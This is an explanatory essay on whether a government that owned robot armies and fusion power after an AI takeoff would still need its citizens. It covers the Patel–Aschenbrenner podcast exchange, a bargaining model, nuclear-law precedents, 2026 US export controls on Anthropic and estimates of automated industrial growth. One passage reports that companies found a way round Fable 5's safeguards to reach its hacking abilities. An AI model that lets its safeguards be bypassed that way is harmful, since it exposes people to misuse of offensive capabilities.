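# Robot armies, fusion power and a government's leverage over society after an AI takeoff

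## Where the question comes from

Governments depend on the people they govern. Citizens and companies pay taxes, soldiers and police carry out orders, and judges and officials run the legal system. Any of these people can refuse, so a government has to offer them something in return for their cooperation. In recent years several writers on artificial intelligence have asked what would happen to this arrangement if machines could supply a state with both its income and its armed force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence to AI, argues that AI could replace people as taxpayers, in the security forces and in the legal system. The paper's closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and so has less reason to listen to its people.

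### The exchange of June 2024

The version of the question with robot armies and fusion power comes from a podcast. In June 2024 Dwarkesh Patel released *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview of about four and a half hours with a friend who had worked at OpenAI. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner that April. He says it was because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. By June he had founded an investment fund and written *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on where he expected AI to go.

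The two men had spent some twenty minutes on whether a government project or private companies should develop superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Patel then began to ask about the period afterwards, when "we're building the robot armies and fusion reactors". Aschenbrenner interrupted to say that only the government would get to build robot armies. Patel said that now he was worried, and brought up the fusion reactors again. Aschenbrenner answered that the country does the same with nuclear weapons today. Patel worried that a government with its own robot armies would need nothing from existing society, which would leave society without leverage. Aschenbrenner replied, "They don't have that today."

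Patel thought they did, because people hold capital that the government wants, and he asked why Boeing had gone private after the Second World War. (The example is loose, since Boeing was a private contractor throughout the war.) Aschenbrenner repeated that the government has the biggest guns, and that institutions, constitutions, courts and legal restraints keep it in check. Patel then asked what the companies inside the project would want from everyone outside it if they already had robot factories and everyone else was decades behind. Aschenbrenner called that a separate issue of economic distribution. He did not know the answer, thought it would be "rough", and saw no alternative.

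Aschenbrenner had given fuller reasons earlier in the conversation. He expected the computing clusters that train the best AI to cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more, so that at most two or three companies could compete. A company with a six-month lead might then be able to overthrow the government. Leaving AI to private firms would therefore mean betting on a chief executive as "benevolent dictator", and he would rather bet on institutions that have lasted. He pointed out that the American military could already kill every civilian in the country, yet checks and balances have held for more than 200 years. He also cited the *Landfrieden*, the public peace of the Holy Roman Empire, under which a town with a grievance against its neighbour went to court instead of to war. He wanted Congress to control the AI project's money, allied countries to have a say in the project, and the courts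 and the First Amendment to keep their force.

If the point of the race with China is to keep a top-down authoritarian system from winning, Patel asked, why put the most important technology there is under top-down control? He argued that a government could use superintelligence to seize power just as a company could, and he named Donald Trump, then the most likely next president, as someone he would not trust with it. He also thought Aschenbrenner's account of history made the institutions look sturdier than they were. They had nearly broken several times, and he considered dictatorship the default state of mankind. He preferred wide deployment. If McDonald's, JP Morgan and some random startup all had AI workers, he argued, the gains would spread as they did in the Industrial Revolution. He conceded that Aschenbrenner might have a point if AI went from human level to superintelligence in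 about a year. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), he still opposed a government takeover but granted that if only one body could build robot armies, it should not be a private company.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* that the question about trade never got an answer. "That seems kind of important?" he wrote. Aschenbrenner had explained what he thought would stop a government from attacking its citizens, but not why it would still need them.

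### Takeoff, robot armies and fusion

An AI takeoff is a short period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, while technology in general speeds up. Aschenbrenner explains how this could happen in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Better training methods have been letting the same computing power achieve roughly three times as much each year, a gain of about half an order of magnitude. Once AI can do the work of an AI researcher, a company could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers. He thinks they could make ten years of such progress, a gain of about 100,000-fold, in a year or less.

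He guesses that a million times more research effort would bring only a tenfold speed-up, because researchers need computing power to run experiments and the automated researchers would have no more of it than the human ones. He also allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which could delay the speed-up by a couple of years.

Aschenbrenner expects the superintelligence at the end of this process to solve robotics, which he regards as mainly a software problem by now, and then to run factories staffed by robots that build more factories. This is called an industrial explosion, meaning rapid growth of physical output once machines can build more machines without human labour.

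A robot army is a force of armed machines, including drones, that can fight or police with few or no human soldiers. Parts of one already exist. Ukraine, with an economy 1/125 the size of America's, makes about eight million drones a year, according to an article in Small Wars Journal. Drones can destroy things cheaply, but governing a population takes much more than that, and machines that could patrol a street or search a house are much further off. Manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, according to a participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, but the robots are not very useful yet.

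Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen, into helium. No fusion plant supplies an electricity grid yet, but the fuel is plentiful, and a working reactor would give its owner a large source of energy that does not depend on oil or gas. Patel mentioned fusion without explaining it. In his argument it seems to serve as a kind of income, because whoever owns the power plants and the robot factories can make things without asking anyone for money or labour.

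### Three claims

The exchange runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

One assumption behind the question is that only the government would have robot armies and perhaps fusion power. That could happen because the law bars everyone else or because nobody else is able to build them. Aschenbrenner had the legal reason in mind when he wrote that only the government "will get to" build robot armies, as with nuclear weapons. Patel was describing a project with technology decades ahead of everyone outside it. The difference matters most for fusion. In *The Project*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on government control, Aschenbrenner notes that private companies built civilian nuclear power after the state had reserved the weapons for itself, and he expects civilian uses of superintelligence to go the same way. On that analogy, fusion would end up in private hands.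 Patel's fear of a fusion monopoly therefore has to rest on the project's head start, because the nuclear precedent doesn't support it.

Another claim is that society would lose leverage it now has. Aschenbrenner denied in the interview that society has any such leverage, but this is hard to reconcile with his essays. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the series, he warns that a dictator could programme a robotic military and police for perfect obedience, with "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions". If robots would remove that risk, then rulers face it today, and the people who might rebel or refuse have some leverage over them. He could reply that he counts such refusals as part of institutions, since *The Project* lists generals who refuse illegal orders among the checks on the government's power. That is fair, but then part of what he calls law consists of people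 who can refuse, and replacing them with machines removes that part unless somebody builds it back in. In the interview he proposed doing so by programming AI systems to follow the constitution.

Aschenbrenner makes the third claim, that law would still bind a government that had such machines, and his case depends on it. He calls his argument Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted institutions that had stood the test of time more than newly designed ones. Mowshowitz objects that superintelligence obviously invalidates the test of time. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which favours strong oversight of a national programme, similarly argues that traditional checks and balances were not designed for such a concentration of power. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the problems would arrive far too fast for human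 institutions to handle.

These objections are mostly assertion, and Aschenbrenner has evidence against them. American governments have held overwhelming force since 1945 without using it to abolish the courts, so such force is compatible with the rule of law. But they also needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers throughout that time, and we cannot tell from the record how much of their restraint came from law and how much from that need. There is no clear precedent among modern democracies for a state that has overwhelming force but doesn't need its people in these ways.

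Patel's worry applies only if the state alone has the machines, no longer needs its people, and is not restrained by law. Aschenbrenner accepts the first condition for robot armies and thinks the second changes little, because he is confident that law will restrain the state. Someone less confident has to ask how much the state's need for its people protected them.

### How much could people ask for?

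Leverage means what one side can withhold or do that makes the other side change its conduct. Neither Patel nor Aschenbrenner tried to measure it. The following model is a deliberate simplification and comes from neither of them. It treats the state as a single bargainer that cares only about what it gets, with no law or conscience to hold it back, and it uses three quantities in the same units:

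- Y is what the state gets with people's cooperation.
- A is what it can produce without them.
- C is the cost of coercion, what a government loses by forcing people to comply instead of winning their consent.

Suppose people demand a concession worth x, such as a tax cut or a limit on police powers. If the state agrees, it keeps Y − x. If it turns its back on them, it has A. If it forces them, and forced work yields as much as willing work, it gets Y − C. Agreeing is the better choice as long as x is smaller than both Y − A and C, so the most the state would concede is the smaller of the two:

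limit = min(Y − A, C)

Suppose Y = 100, A = 20 and C = 50. Doing without people would cost the state Y − A = 80, and forcing them would cost it C = 50, so it will concede up to 50 before it resorts to force. If robot forces cut C to 10, the limit falls to 10, even though people are as productive as before and the state needs them just as much. If instead C stays at 50 but automated factories and new energy sources raise A to 95, the limit falls to 5, because the state would lose only that much by doing without people.

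In the model, Patel's remark about capital refers to the gap between Y and A. Aschenbrenner is right that civilians today could not survive an army determined to annihilate them, but this does not show that the government has no need of them. A state that destroyed its own population would have no one left to tax and would be left with A at best, and today A is small.

Political theorists have also long studied the cost of coercion. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Robinson and Acemoglu (2005) argue that elites may have to create democracy when repression costs enough and the public does not believe their promises of lesser concessions. Handing over political power makes the promise credible. By the same reasoning, if repression becomes cheaper, elites lose some of the force of one of their reasons for sharing power.

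Two of the assumptions understate how much people could ask for. Forced work is usually worse than willing work, especially where a supervisor can't easily judge it. If forced work yielded only 70 instead of 100, the state with robot forces would get 70 − 10 = 60 by coercion, and people could demand up to 40 instead of 10. Engineers and doctors would keep a good deal of leverage against robot police but very little against automated production, because with A at 95 people could demand at most 5, however badly they work under guard.

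The other assumption is that people whom the state ignores stay quiet, and they might not. Suppose that A is 95 but an abandoned population could do 30 worth of damage to factories and power lines before the state stopped it. Walking away would then leave the state with 65, so it would concede up to 35 to keep the peace. If robot guards could prevent the damage, it would again concede at most 5.

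## Why a government might be the only holder

Aschenbrenner took it for granted that only the government would get to build robot armies. This could happen in several ways. The government's technology could be so far ahead that few could catch up, or it could run the AI project itself. Congress could bar everyone else by law, as it did with nuclear energy in 1946. Or the government could leave the technology with companies and take it over in an emergency. Some of these routes are much easier to reverse than others.

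### A lead that few can follow

Aschenbrenner expected the cost of computers to keep the number of competitors small, and he did not expect that cost to fall quickly. He told Patel that chips improve too slowly for a $100 billion computer to cost $1,000 within Patel's lifetime, and that nobody will run the best AI on a phone. He expected the models that companies give away to be about two years behind the best ones. That gap is modest in normal times, but by his comparison, a couple of years in a takeoff could take an army from horses to fighter jets.

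A country would need a very large lead in AI to dominate its rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for this. AI would have to increase military power suddenly, because during gradual progress rivals could keep up, or attack the project once they saw where it was heading. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still retaliate doesn't have to give in. A government needs a much smaller lead over its own citizens and companies, because they have no nuclear weapons. A lead too small to matter against China could still put a government beyond challenge at home.

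Leads may not last. Patel recalled that General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wanted the United States to secure the rights to every uranium deposit in the world after the war. Groves didn't know how much uranium there was, or that the Soviet Union had large deposits. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

The bigger difficulty is that private companies build the best AI in the United States, so a runaway lead would belong to one of them. That company could build a robot army, and the government would become the sole holder only if it stepped in.

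### A state-run project

Aschenbrenner pictured a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the owners of large data centres, rather than officials training the models themselves. He modelled it on Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 American programme in which private companies developed Covid vaccines that the government had promised to buy. He thought the government would act late and chaotically, once everyone could see what was happening. The idea has some official support. In November 2024, as Katzke and Futerman report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI with general human-level ability.

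As a historical argument, he cited the *Landfrieden*, which he called a 500-year achievement that private superintelligence would overturn. He was probably thinking of 1495, when the assembly of the Holy Roman Empire permanently banned private feuds and the emperor set up a new court to hear disputes. This is a better precedent for settling disputes in court than for giving a single holder all the force. The Empire had no standing army, and the court relied on princes, who kept their own troops, to enforce its judgments. Feuding declined while hundreds of rulers still had arms, which is closer to the balance of power that Patel was defending.

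Aschenbrenner also argued that private companies could never protect their models from foreign spies, so China, Russia and North Korea would soon have whatever an American company had. Patel asked why a government would do better, and Aschenbrenner answered that only governments have experience guarding such things. Their record is mixed, though. Katzke and Futerman point out that the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. They add that if spies can get in, rivals will keep pace and the project will gain little, but that keeping spies out might lead rivals to attack the data centres while they still can.

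Another reason is that a company might overthrow the government. Patel compared an AI developer to a maker of industrial fertiliser, which could probably blow up Washington and which nobody expects to be benevolent. Aschenbrenner replied that a fertiliser maker couldn't bring down the government. Patel said that a company with a year's lead on superintelligence would worry him, but so would a president with the same lead, and that he could find no case in which a government project was obviously better.

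Private companies have long made weapons. Boeing built the B-29 bomber, which Aschenbrenner described as a bigger wartime research project than the atomic bomb, and later the B-52. A government can be the only holder of bombers without making them, but it then depends on the company that does, and the company can ask for something in return. A state project with its own robot factories would end that dependence, so it would be a bigger change than another defence contract.

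Patel called nationalisation a "one-way function" and wanted to wait for evidence that a fast takeoff was happening. Aschenbrenner agreed that nobody would nationalise before the situation was clear. But waiting is risky too, because a government that acts in an emergency has little time to write limits into the project and keeps the machines afterwards.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that a country racing to build superintelligence to protect liberal democracy from China could lose its own democracy. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage over foreign armies. It would then also give the few people who control it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, making a coup far more likely. The project would have to be fast and secret, which would leave Congress and the public little chance to shape it.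 If nobody found a way to limit the controllers' power, Katzke and Futerman write, the best outcome might be "enlightened despotism".

This is no argument for leaving superintelligence to companies, because a chief executive would have the same advantage. Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China to agree that neither will build it. They treat the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which contradicts their own definition of the game.)

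Let p be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever 10p > 1 + p, which means p > 1/9. With these numbers, a state should hold back even if it thinks the other side is 80% likely to race.

But the result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for winning alone, which is only slightly better than the payoff for a race that nobody wins. If a lone winner got 9, holding back would be the better choice only when p > 1/2. If it got more than 10, racing would be better whatever the other side did. Someone who trusts American institutions to survive victory, as Aschenbrenner does, will choose a high number. The game can't resolve that disagreement, because its result depends on which number is chosen.

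### The nuclear precedent

When Aschenbrenner compared robot armies to nuclear weapons, he was referring to a legal monopoly, of which the United States has had two versions. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* banned private bombs and also gave a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. Private owners lost their title and received compensation. The Commission also owned every plant that made such material, except research facilities too small to supply a bomb within a reasonable time. It could hire companies to run its plants, under frequent inspection.

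Private use of atomic energy required a licence, which the Commission could issue only after a report had gone to Congress and Congress had sat for ninety days. Congress ruled out licences for any activity that would produce fissionable material, including as a by-product. This effectively kept companies out of nuclear power, since an ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium. Even data on producing power counted as secret, and anyone who passed on secrets to harm the United States could be executed. The core of the technology became a government monopoly, according to *Nuclear Power*, an article in the Michigan Law Review.

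Congress loosened this in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. Qualified companies that were not under foreign control could now own and run reactors under licences of up to forty years. The government still owned the fuel, and companies paid to use it on terms meant to stop any user from building a weapon. Government ownership of the fuel lasted only until 1964, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. The ban on private atomic weapons stayed. If Congress declared a war or national emergency, the Commission could also reclaim the fuel and order the operation of private reactors, with compensation for any damage.

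Several things had changed since 1946. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, which, according to *Atomic Energy Acts*, another encyclopedia entry, made extreme secrecy obsolete and increased the United States' need for allies. The Republican majority on the congressional committee in charge had always favoured private ownership. The Commission also wanted change, and TIME's *THE ATOM* describes its plan to let companies buy, lease or borrow nuclear fuel and build their own reactors. None of this was a reason to release the bomb. Reactors are useful to people who don't want weapons, and as long as the government kept track of the fuel, it could allow private reactors and forbid private weapons.

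Congress partly undid that earlier takeover in eight years, which answers part of Patel's worry that nobody can undo one. But by then a rival had caught up, and Congress wanted private industry to develop nuclear power. A government with its own robot factories and an unmatched lead would face neither pressure.

The delay also mattered less than it would in a takeoff, because nobody had a commercial reactor in 1946 and companies lost little by waiting. Patel similarly said that civilian nuclear power arrived about a decade after the bomb, whereas AI would unlock all its uses at once. If decades of progress came in a year or two, eight years of exclusive control could determine who owned what for a very long time.

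### Robots and reactors under the same rule

For robots, the 1954 arrangement would mean that companies could build and sell the machines but only the government could have armed ones. Congress could easily write that rule, but it would be harder to enforce than the ban on private bombs, because bombs require fissile material, which is scarce and difficult to make. Armed robots need no comparable ingredient, and can share motors, cameras and chips with robots that carry boxes. A company with a large civilian robot factory would therefore always be partway to having an army. To get a monopoly as firm as the nuclear one, the government would have to control the factories, or the chips and AI models that run the machines, which would be much closer to the 1946 Act.

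The 1946 monopoly covered fission reactors because they made bomb material. A fusion plant needs no uranium or plutonium, so a government would have less reason to keep it for itself. Its neutrons could make plutonium if someone put uranium around the reactor, but inspections could deal with that. The 1954 Act defines atomic energy as energy released by "nuclear fission or nuclear transformation", which is broad enough to include fusion, so the Commission could have required licences. But licensing is much less restrictive than a monopoly, and private companies already build experimental fusion machines. Apart from the head start that Patel feared, the most likely cause of a government monopoly on fusion would be an emergency.

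### Taking over in an emergency

Aschenbrenner mentioned in passing to Patel that companies might simply be "DPA'd", so that all their computing power went to the government. He meant the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president make companies put government orders ahead of other customers. If a president used it on the owners of the largest data centres, the government could have most of the computing power for advanced AI while the companies still owned the buildings. In theory, this would be easier to reverse than nationalisation.

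It is unclear how much the law would hold a president back. Patel asked people who work on AI policy in Washington about nationalisation, and they told him it was very hard and subject to procedural limits. When he asked whether those limits or the Supreme Court would stop the government in the case of superintelligence, they guessed that it would go ahead. This is an anecdote about a few people in early 2024, but it became easier to believe in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, against the AI company Anthropic.

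The department's letter reached Anthropic on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from the new models Fable 5, which was on general release, and Mythos 5, which was more powerful. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both off for every customer to be sure of complying. The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a way round Fable's safeguards that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed this, saying that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

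The department lifted the control on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if the company did not keep these commitments. Fortune (2026) adds that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release.

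Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, call this the government's most significant intervention so far in an AI company's operations. They also report doubts about whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to a model. OpenAI got no such letter, but at the government's request it limited GPT-5.6 to partners whom officials had approved. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

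Officials could take a leading model off the market within hours, without a new law. For a few days at the end of June, they also decided which organisations could use Mythos 5. But they didn't take the model for themselves. Anthropic kept its engineers and models throughout, and it was already suing the Pentagon in a separate dispute.

### What the government controls in late 2026

The formal rules are much less demanding than that letter. Ten days before it arrived, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or permit system. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), notes that the order still sets up many procedures, including secret tests that the National Security Agency runs.

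On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties and doesn't settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The text allows that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

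On 3 December the White House announced that the companies are to have their internal teams and auditors by the end of the year and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of fissile material and the plants that produced it, and the 1954 Act kept a licence requirement and a ban on private weapons. American law on frontier AI has no equivalent. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a transparent and fair process. Until Congress passes such a statute, the companies have promises that nobody can enforce, and officials have a power of uncertain legality that they have already used once.

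## How fast automated factories could build an army

A government that controlled the best AI models would have the software for a robot army, but someone would still have to build the robots. Patel pictured a project whose robot factories were decades ahead of everyone else's. Whether that could happen depends on how quickly machines could make more machines and how long rivals would have to respond.

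### Workers as the limit

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, starts from the fact that a country can build more factories than it has people to staff. Extra factories would stand empty, he explains, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out buildings and machines.

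If robots could do the work, factories could make their own workers. Output could go into building more robots and factories, which would make more of both, without the twenty-year wait for a new worker to grow up. Binder expects a mass-produced humanoid robot to cost tens of thousands of dollars, because it needs much the same parts as a car. Unitree already sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. A $30,000 robot that worked round the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would do about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks.

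All this assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Binder defines as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. In August 2026 he thought no system was close to it, and his own attempts to automate his job had failed. He argues that once AI can do every job people do remotely, it will also be able to run a robot, because some of those jobs already demand real-time control and spatial reasoning. He also says the hardware is good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through them. That is good evidence that machines can do skilled work under competent control, but weaker evidence about speed and cost, since remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present.

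### From directed workers to robot factories

An industrial expansion could begin before robots do the physical work. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group Forethought calls a rough note, describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers. They would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI would advise each of them in real time and use the recordings to reorganise whole factories. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold. It multiplies factors of two for more productive workers, three for better-run organisations and two for office workers who move to manual jobs, then rounds the result down from twelve.

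The factor of three looks too high. Binder cites American data showing that a plant near the top of its industry produces roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. He thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between good plants and bad ones, because the rest reflects things like location and pricing. Doubling the number of manual workers would also require more machines and materials. In any case, people would still be doing the physical work at this stage, so a government would need their cooperation.

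Over time robots would take over more of the work, until they could do all of it, including making robots. No single robot would copy itself. Forethought describes a network of factories that make parts for machines, which make parts for other machines, and so on until the network can reproduce the whole. It estimates how long the robots would take to double in number in two ways:

- American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value in 2022 for every dollar of plant and equipment. If all of that became new plant, the stock would double in about two years. AI management might make this two to four times faster.
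- A $100,000 robot that did the work of six labourers on $40,000 a year would earn back its cost in five months. But the robots would also need new factories, and building those quickly is expensive, which lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineering might bring it back to about one.

Forethought is less confident in its robot calculation than in its factory one. The main text gives a doubling time for robots "on the order of a year", while the appendix gives "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, so even the slower estimate would be a large change.

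Robots should also get cheaper as factories make more of them. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the number takes a year to double at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, there would be 8 times as many robots after three years, 64 times as many after four and a half, and 512 times as many after five and a quarter. But factories, power lines and other equipment may not get cheaper as quickly, which would slow the growth.

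Forethought's last stage is nanotechnology, meaning atomic-scale machines that could build almost anything. Smaller things are quicker to build, and bacteria multiply faster than animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought takes days or weeks as the fastest the machines could double. Animals show that complicated things can reproduce that quickly, but nobody knows how to make something that reproduces like a fly and can also build drones. Nanotechnology is by far the most speculative stage, and a government could have a very large robot army without it.

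### Binder's estimate

Binder starts from the American government's records of what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of input-output table in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict the country's 1950 steel needs to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could rearm. The latest detailed tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry holds.

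The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. Write x for the list of what every industry produces in a year. The table A gives the materials and services that each unit of output uses up, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the buildings and machines needed to produce one unit a year. If every industry grows at the same rate g, then

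x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The last term is the new factories and machines. Von Neumann's rate is the value of g at which some mix of industries satisfies the equation exactly.

Suppose an economy has only one industry. Each dollar of output uses up 40 cents of supplies and 10 cents of replacement parts, and producing a dollar's worth a year takes 70 cents' worth of plant. That leaves a surplus of 50 cents. If all of it goes into new plant, the growth rate is g = 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71 a year, and output doubles in about a year. The calculation uses the amount of plant that present methods require, so it needs no forecast of new inventions.

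Using the real tables, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical series from the same year, gives the details. Here are his results for factories that run day and night with normal stops for maintenance. Each row adds one obstacle to those above it.

| What the estimate takes into account | Years to double |
|---|---|
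| Free labour | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.9 |
| Dearer mining and energy | 1.0 |
| Time to build factories and install equipment | 1.2 |
| Some output going to people | 2.2 |

At today's working hours, and with every obstacle except the last, the economy would take about a year and a half to double. If it also dropped the offices that only human staff need and returned to older methods that used less machinery and more labour, Binder estimates that the doubling time would fall to between four and eight months, though he is less sure of these figures.

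In the tables in Binder's article, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's working hours. These figures don't really support his claim that such a rise would not slow growth significantly. Growth would still be extremely fast by any historical standard, but a head start would be worth much less.

The last row of the table reflects a political choice to give people a share of the output, which makes the doubling time nearly twice as long. A government that reinvested that share in machines instead would see faster growth. Binder thinks competition between countries would push them all to reinvest more.

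### A slow start

These rates apply to an economy already arranged for growth, unlike today's. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output and would have to reach about 17%, while robots would need only 1.4%. In the part of the series on the transition, Binder models how quickly the country could get there without letting anyone's consumption fall. He uses energy output as the best measure of the economy's size, since everything needs energy and it is slow to expand. Energy output would probably take four to five years to double, then only about two to double again.

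If factories ran day and night, the number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach the hundreds of millions by the eighth. The research group Epoch AI estimated from the supply of parts that manufacturers might make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

A government could build an army before the whole economy doubled, because output of machinery and metals doubles within months in the model. If it took 5% of those 20 million robots in the fourth year, it would have a million machines, compared with about 1.3 million people on active duty in the American military today. Most of the machines would be factory robots, which would make poor soldiers, but the same plants could make robots better suited to fighting.

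This model measures time from the point when AI can replace workers everywhere, and a single planner then makes every investment correctly. Real investors would hesitate, and there would be mistakes at the first automated building sites. Binder accepts that these problems would add time. He also points out that industry will probably have shifted towards automation before the model's starting point, which would save some time.

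### What a head start is worth

If output doubles every T years, a country that starts L years before an otherwise equal rival will have 2^(L/T) times the rival's output. If output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives the country 2² = 4 times the rival's output, which is Binder's figure. If it doubles every two years, the same head start gives the country only twice the rival's output.

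If a rival steals the technology six months after the leader begins and starts building at once, the leader would have only 1.4 times the rival's output with a one-year doubling time, or 1.2 times with a two-year one. Those ratios assume that both sides start with equal industry and grow at the same pace. A thief gets designs and software but not factories, so the result also depends on how much industry each side had at the start. With a one-year doubling time, a rival that started with twice the leader's industry would be ahead despite the delay, since the leader would have only 1.4 / 2 = 0.7 times its output. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill of Forethought discuss whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one.

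A leading country can also lose its advantage by consuming a larger share of its output than its rival does. Binder imagines two equal countries that could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. One reinvests all its output and the other reinvests half, and after two years the first has about twice the output of the second. By the same reasoning, a country with a fourfold lead that reinvested half its output would lose the lead in about three and a half years to a rival that reinvested everything.

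At the beginning, a two-year head start would give the leader less than a fourfold advantage in machinery. In Binder's model, energy output can't double in the first two years, no matter how much people are willing to give up. Rivals would still have time to respond.

Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a technological lead of 30 years, enough for military dominance. If so, even a modest industrial lead could become decisive. Turning that lead into weapons would take time, but a government would sooner gain the much smaller lead it needs over its own citizens.

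### What could slow it down

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists nine arguments against growth of this kind, including regulation and production bottlenecks. Binder answers most of the familiar ones, some better than others.

Chips may be the hardest part of the supply to expand. Commenters on Binder's series objected that the most advanced chips come from a very complex industry with long lead times, which extra spending may not speed up. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that starting more factories sooner can make up for long lead times. But an input can be a small part of the cost and still be hard to replace. He acknowledged that he hadn't studied chips in detail, and that a larger category in his tables could contain a hidden bottleneck. He also relies on an estimate of the computing power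 needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. At the central figure, one $425,000 server replaces more than a hundred workers. If the true figure were a hundred times higher, the server would replace about one.

Machine tools would also be scarce at first. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and the wages of construction workers, and thinks factories might employ more people during the boom. For a few years, then, the government could depend on industrial workers more than it does now.

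Some tasks may resist automation for a long time. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links, because production can't run faster than its slowest essential step. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works if most people can learn the remaining task, but a lorry driver would need years of retraining to be much help adjusting chipmaking equipment. The people who did the remaining tasks could also stop the whole system by refusing to work, which matters more to Patel's question than the growth rate.

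Regulation could delay the build-out, but Binder doubts that it could prevent it. If a state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring one, and a country that banned them would fall behind countries that didn't. In a 2026 interview, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he argues that output could still double about every year under heavy regulation. His argument is more convincing where companies compete across borders than where all the leading countries share the same safety rules. But in Patel's scenario, regulation would not slow the government at all, because the government could exempt its own factories. It could also use the rules to keep others out.

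A government building an army doesn't need consumers, so weak demand would not stop it as it might stop a company. One commenter asked who would buy all the goods automated factories could make, since people can use only so many cars. Another answered that arms races have no natural limit.

The best reason to doubt that a single country would pull away is how long it would take. For the first four or five years, the leader would be building factories and power stations on a scale that satellites could hardly miss, giving rivals time to catch up or attack the sites, as Katzke and Futerman expect when progress is gradual.

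### Military robots in late 2026

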